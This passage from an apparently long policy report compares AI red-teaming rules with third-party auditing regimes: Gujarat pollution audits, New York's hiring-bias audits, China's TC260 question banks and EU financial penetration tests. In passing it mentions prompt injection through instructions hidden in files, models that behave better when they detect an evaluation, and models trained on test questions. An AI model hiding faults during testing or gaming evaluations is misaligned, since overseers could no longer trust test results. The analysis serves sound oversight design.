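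**Testers who learn.** When a skilled tester makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. That one trial can provide far more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a one-in-1,000 fault. But if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure provides very little evidence. When a company reports only how often its attacks succeed, readers can't tell which kind of campaign it ran.

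Models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation. If a model behaves better during the test, *p*, the chance that a probe elicits a failure, is lower there than it will be in use, and running more probes does not correct for this.

The largest error comes from using the wrong *p* in the formula. Larkfield's contractors couldn't trigger the inbox fault from a chat window, so for them *p* was zero, and even 5,000 probes would not have found it. If testers with the right access had a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would have had an 88% chance of finding the fault.

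A law that required a minimum number of probes would therefore be easy to satisfy with a poor test. A program could reword 50 prompts 100 times each and produce 5,000 probes overnight. With ρ = 0.1, they would find the one-in-1,000 fault only about 37% of the time, but the report's chart would look just as good. A better rule would require companies to state how many distinct prompts they used, how many answers they collected for each and what the testers could connect to the model. Companies rarely disclose such figures. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one rate of harmful answers given with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

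### The auditors of Gujarat

The experiments so far leave open who should do the testing. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested that question in a different industry. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, they ran a randomized experiment on real companies with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit firms needed a new certificate every two years and could work for the same factory for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A factory that filed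 no report risked losing its water and electricity.

A factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and the average price was about 24,000. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory would cost around 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Factories, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

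The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
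| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to a sample of factories under the ordinary system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory obeying the law.

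The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the drop wasn't simply due to more honest firms joining. Auditors still reported more readings just below the limit than the colleges did, so some false reporting remained.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the new group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they think those readings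 were genuine.

The reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

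The researchers changed everything at once, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that some parts would work alone. Without the checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

### How far Gujarat applies to AI

Auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest as AI testers whom a developer chooses and pays. The Illinois audit law reduces that conflict only slightly, and it doesn't provide for re-checking a random sample of the auditors' work. Gujarat's experience suggests that formal safeguards like these may fail when the client decides whether to hire the auditor again. Textile factories in 2009 are a weak basis for estimating how often they would fail in AI, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not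 hold in other sectors.

The first difficulty in copying the experiment is that AI testers have no agreed quantity to measure. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two teams could sample the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment, and a large gap between their readings was good evidence that one of them had cheated. But two honest red teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same models, as Zollo and colleagues found. A regulator that paid testers for agreeing with a second team might punish the team that had found more. Testers would also learn to use the second team's method, so red teaming would become narrower and more like a benchmark.

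Some questions about a test have one right answer, such as how many days the testers worked, which version they had and whether they had an email account. A second team could check the answers against the records without warning, and could rerun a sample of the reported attacks on the same version. These checks would expose a company that had invented its tests, but not Larkfield, which, unlike Gujarat's auditors, reported accurately on a poor test.

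A regulator could plant faults and count how many the testers find. Kaur recommends trying a test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to learn how often the test detects it. Duflo and colleagues mention a related idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Testers might receive ten copies of a model, three of them altered to obey instructions hidden in files, and earn a bonus for each altered copy they caught. Larkfield's eight contractors would have caught none, whatever they wrote in their report. But developers would have to cooperate in making the altered copies, and testers who are good at finding planted faults might still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

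The second difficulty is the supply of testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed. In AI, the EU's Code already has an exemption for companies that can't find a qualified outside evaluator. Random assignment does little good if only two testers are available, and the one chosen might be an expert in cyberattacks when the model's main danger lies in biology. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, which seems sensible for testers who may need weeks to understand a new model.

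Having only a few testing firms might help in one way, because a well-known firm has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle but point to the United States, where a handful of large firms dominated financial auditing and credit rating, yet their reports weren't reliably of high quality without supervision.

The fee may be the easiest part to copy. In Gujarat, the central fund paid nearly twice the market price because the market price didn't cover the work. If a public body set the fee for testing Larkfield's model and collected the money from developers, the testers could afford to spend ten weeks on it, and Larkfield would gain nothing by looking for someone cheaper. Anthropic's suggestion of pooled or public money for evaluators would partly achieve this.

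Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour only where the regulator was ready to act on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten during the year before the experiment. The AI Office had not publicly done anything comparable by early December 2026.

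## How other compulsory tests and audits have worked

Three other compulsory regimes are closer to AI red teaming than pollution audits are. New York City makes employers audit their hiring software for bias and prescribes the calculation to use. China requires companies to assess the safety of chatbots and similar services and sets a pass mark. The EU makes its most important financial firms undergo simulated cyberattacks lasting at least 12 weeks. AI red-teaming rules mostly leave companies to decide how to score a test, what counts as a pass and how long to spend.

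### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

The auditor compares the results for men and women and for people of different races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software produced a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing the figure, although it could still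 face a lawsuit under other laws.

#### Why so few audits appeared

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published a report.

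This may not be mass disobedience, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers lease the same program and each gives its score a weight of 40%. An employer that gives the interview 35% needs an audit, while one that gives it 45% doesn't. Nobody outside either company knows the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

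Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer might not use such software, might have sent its notices by email, or might have put the report on an obscure page. The 5% figure is therefore the share of employers that demonstrated compliance, and nobody knows how many had to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the software for New York jobs, so the law changed some behaviour. The sample was also limited to employers likely to interest Cornell graduates, and the search took place only about four months after the law took effect.

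#### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, but it didn't answer their questions, so they couldn't say why.

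An employer has a clear reason to hide a bad result, because publishing it could help a federal regulator or a rejected candidate's lawyer. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for withholding it, or in theory $547,500 a year, but that could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case. Larkfield's managers would face the same problem if their testers wrote down the inbox fault.

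Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. Still, many employers in the larger set published unflattering numbers.

The numbers were often unreliable, because in 83% of the audits the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants in an audit belonged to one group, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants.

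About one report in six used invented "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too little real data. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. When every group's scores are drawn at random from the same range, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1 however biased the software is. Such an audit can use an independent auditor and the correct formula, and report an excellent result, without testing the software.

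#### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

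The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and asking for demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

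#### What carries over to AI red teaming

The Comptroller's comparison is a warning for the AI Office, because two groups of reviewers had the same documents and one group missed most of the potential problems. The Code of Practice gives the AI Office much more detail than New York's summaries contain, but the extra detail helps only if someone with enough time and knowledge reads it.

The problem of scope applies only partly to AI red-teaming. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to check than the weight an employer gives to a score, and few enough companies train models above it that officials could list them. However, the Code lets a company make the first judgement on whether a change to a model is material, or whether a new model is as safe as an old one. If the company wrongly decides it doesn't need a new test, outsiders will see only that no test took place, as in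 New York.

New York also put the duty on employers, most of which lease the software. They and their auditors typically lack direct access to its inner workings or training data. Article 55 avoids this problem by putting the duty on the company that develops the model.

A bias audit is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, since the auditor calculates set figures and doesn't look for unexpected failures. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If an auditor can produce an uninformative result with a fixed formula, a red team, which has no formula to follow, has even more freedom to do so.

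### China's question banks

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI calls for a security assessment. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document sets a clear standard for this assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. It includes numerical pass marks, which the American and European rules lack.

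| What the company tests | Size of the question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of those risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic discrimination, disclosing trade secrets and giving inaccurate medical information. The company has to run the 1,000-question test in three ways, using human reviewers, a list of keywords and a program that classifies text. A model that refused every question would fail the test in the last row of the table. Such a model would be useless, but it would pass the other two tests.

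When a company files its service with the authorities, it submits a report that marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. The company may do the assessment itself, in which case the people responsible, including its legal representative, must sign the report. Signing makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know a result was invented.

A national standard, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It is officially only "recommended", but it supports the authorities' work on filing and testing. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which translates the opening of the standard into English, notes that the standard is based on the 2024 document and gives more detail than an earlier draft on matters such as keeping personal information out of training data. The refusal tests have kept the same samples and pass marks, according to the website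 Tech Jacks Solutions. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

#### Whether a pass mark prevents token testing

A pass mark sets a minimum amount of work. Larkfield couldn't satisfy the Chinese rules by having eight contractors try whatever they thought of for two days, because it would need thousands of written questions covering every listed risk. A sample of 1,000 questions is also large enough to separate models that do well on average from those that do badly. A model that gave bad answers to 12% of such questions would have only about a 3% chance of passing, while one that gave bad answers to 8% would pass more than 99% of the time.

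However, the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. Suppose that Larkfield's bank has 2,000 questions, of which 20 (the recommended minimum for some risks) are requests for private information about named people. The model reveals it every time, and gives a bad answer to 2% of the other questions. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of the privacy questions, and the model would give bad answers to all of those and to about 20 of the rest. It would score 97% and pass. With a separate pass mark for each risk, it would fail, although testers would need more than ten questions on each risk to get a reliable result.

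TC260 sets no pass mark for some grave dangers. It tells companies to give close attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological weapons, but none of the 31 risks deals specifically with any of these. A company could meet this instruction with a paragraph in a plan, as it could with the White House's promise of "significant attention".

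#### Training to the test

The company that takes the test also writes the questions, and nothing in TC260's document forbids it from training the model on them. Suppose Larkfield's model gives bad answers to 300 of 1,000 questions. The engineers write better answers, train the model on them and rerun the test, and the model scores 98%. The test has served its purpose if the model has learned a general lesson about privacy or discrimination, but if it has only learned those 300 questions, a user who words one differently may still get the bad answer.

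The two can't be told apart from the score alone. Larkfield could find out which it is by keeping some questions from its engineers until the final test, but it has little reason to make a compulsory test harder. TC260 recommends updating the banks at least once a month, which makes memorising them less useful, though the same company writes the new questions. It would be safer if the authority kept its own secret bank and used it to test a sample of models. Officials can already use TC260's document as a reference for judging a service's safety.

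Pass marks suit harms that are easy to define, but China's pass marks would not have exposed Larkfield's inbox fault. TC260 requires companies to monitor inputs for "injection attacks", which could include an instruction hidden in a file, but its question banks don't test for them. Rules would still need to require companies to look for unexpected failures, as the EU's Code does.

### Simulated attacks on European financial firms

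The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires major financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests. Specialists attack a firm's live computer systems as a criminal gang or a hostile state might, without telling the staff who defend those systems. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows an earlier European framework called TIBER-EU.

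A public authority decides which firms to test. Systemically important banks, the largest payment companies, and the biggest stock exchanges and insurers are included unless the authority finds a test unjustified, and it can add other firms. A firm therefore can't escape by deciding that the rule doesn't apply to it, as a New York employer can. The test has five main stages:

1. The authority notifies the firm, which has six months to list the critical functions that the test will cover, such as payments. The firm's board has to approve the list, and then the authority does.

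2. Outside specialists in threat intelligence study who might attack the firm and how. The firm chooses at least three scenarios, and the authority has to approve the specialists' report.

3. The testers write a plan, which also needs the authority's approval, and then attack for at least 12 weeks. They report every week to the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.

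4. The firm tells its defenders about the test. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, they and the testers replay it together to see what each side did.

5. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing each fault, with its root cause, the staff responsible and the expected completion date.

#### Who may test

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of this kind of testing and at least two other testers with two years each. The testing company must also have insurance and provide at least five references. The firm being tested has to show the authority this evidence before signing a contract, and can't go ahead if the authority objects.

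A financial firm that can't find suitable testers may, in exceptional circumstances, hire less qualified ones if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk. The financial authority can reject the firm's justification before the test begins. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption for AI developers that can't find an outside evaluator, but developers justify using it in a report due at release or later.

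Firms can use their own staff as testers if the authority approves, but they must use outside testers at least every third test. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group for at least a year, which prevents the firm from hiring a friendly team just for the test.

#### What the record shows

In its introduction to the regulation, the Commission describes several lessons from TIBER-EU. Assigning at least two test managers to each test proved valuable, meetings with everyone involved worked best, and gathering the threat intelligence typically took about four weeks. The 12-week minimum is also based on this experience.

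These lessons come from the authorities and concern how to run a test. The regulation does not report how many faults the tests found, how many the firms repaired, or whether tested firms suffered fewer successful attacks. The lessons are therefore good evidence that authorities can supervise long, realistic tests, but weak evidence that the tests make firms safer.

The new rules are also too recent to have much of a track record. A firm that used all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks from notification to repair plan, not counting the authority's approvals. If an authority had notified a firm when the regulation took effect in July 2025, the firm might not have finished until September 2026.

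#### What AI regulators could copy

The leg-up, which is help given to testers during a test, is probably the most useful idea for AI red teaming. In a financial-sector test, Larkfield's contractors could have asked for files and an email account. Giving them an account doesn't make the test unrealistic, because a real attacker might have months to obtain what the testers need in 12 weeks.

A firm can lose the authority's final certificate, called an attestation, by breaking the rules of the test, including those on secrecy, but not simply because the testers broke in. This also gives firms less reason to hire weak testers. An AI law could similarly credit a developer for a well-run test that found serious faults, provided the developer fixed them before release.

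Banks don't tell their defenders about a test, because people who expect an attack behave more carefully. A language model that detects a test may also behave more carefully, but a developer can't prevent this by limiting who knows about the test. Testers would have to make the test look like ordinary use.

Other parts would be harder to copy. Testers of a bank can agree in advance on a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and it is clear whether they reached it. Many AI harms are open to dispute, and a model can give a patient bad advice without any attacker being involved. A 60-week process would also be too slow for companies that release several models a year, although most of that time goes on preparation and paperwork that a regulator could shorten.

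If 15 AI developers each released two major models a year, and each model's test needed two officials to manage it, the AI Office would have to fill 60 assignments a year. That might be realistic with the 100-person safety unit that the Code's drafters wanted, but not if hundreds of models had to be tested.

### Scope, checks and bad results compared

| | New York's hiring law | China's question banks | The EU's financial tests |
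|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The employer decides whether the law applies; the city fixes the calculation | The standard lists the risks; the company writes the questions | The firm proposes; the authority approves |
| Who tests | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | The company or an outside assessor | Outside testers, or approved staff in some tests |
| Who checks | A city department, mainly after complaints | The authority that receives the company's filing | The authority's test managers, at every stage |
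| What follows a bad result | The employer must publish it but need not fix anything | The company explains the failure and may have to give a plan for meeting the requirement | The firm must send the authority a plan for fixing each fault |

In New York, a bad audit result is most likely to hurt the employers honest enough to publish it. European financial firms send their test findings to the authority rather than publishing them, which avoids revealing weaknesses to attackers and makes a frank report less risky. But customers never learn which bank the testers broke into, and they have to trust the authority to insist on repairs.

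A Chinese company whose model misses a pass mark must report that it does not conform and explain why. If it has already tried to meet the requirement, it must also describe its plan for doing so. TC260's document sets no penalty, so the outcome depends on how strictly the authority treats the filing.

The timing of the check may matter as much as the consequences. A rule like New York's would let Larkfield finish its two-day test and publish a favourable summary, and an official might look at it only if somebody complained. Under China's rules, an official would receive the scores for questions that Larkfield had written. Under the EU's financial rules, a test manager would see the plan before the contractors started, and could refuse to approve it if it tested a model that sends email only by spending two days in a chat window.
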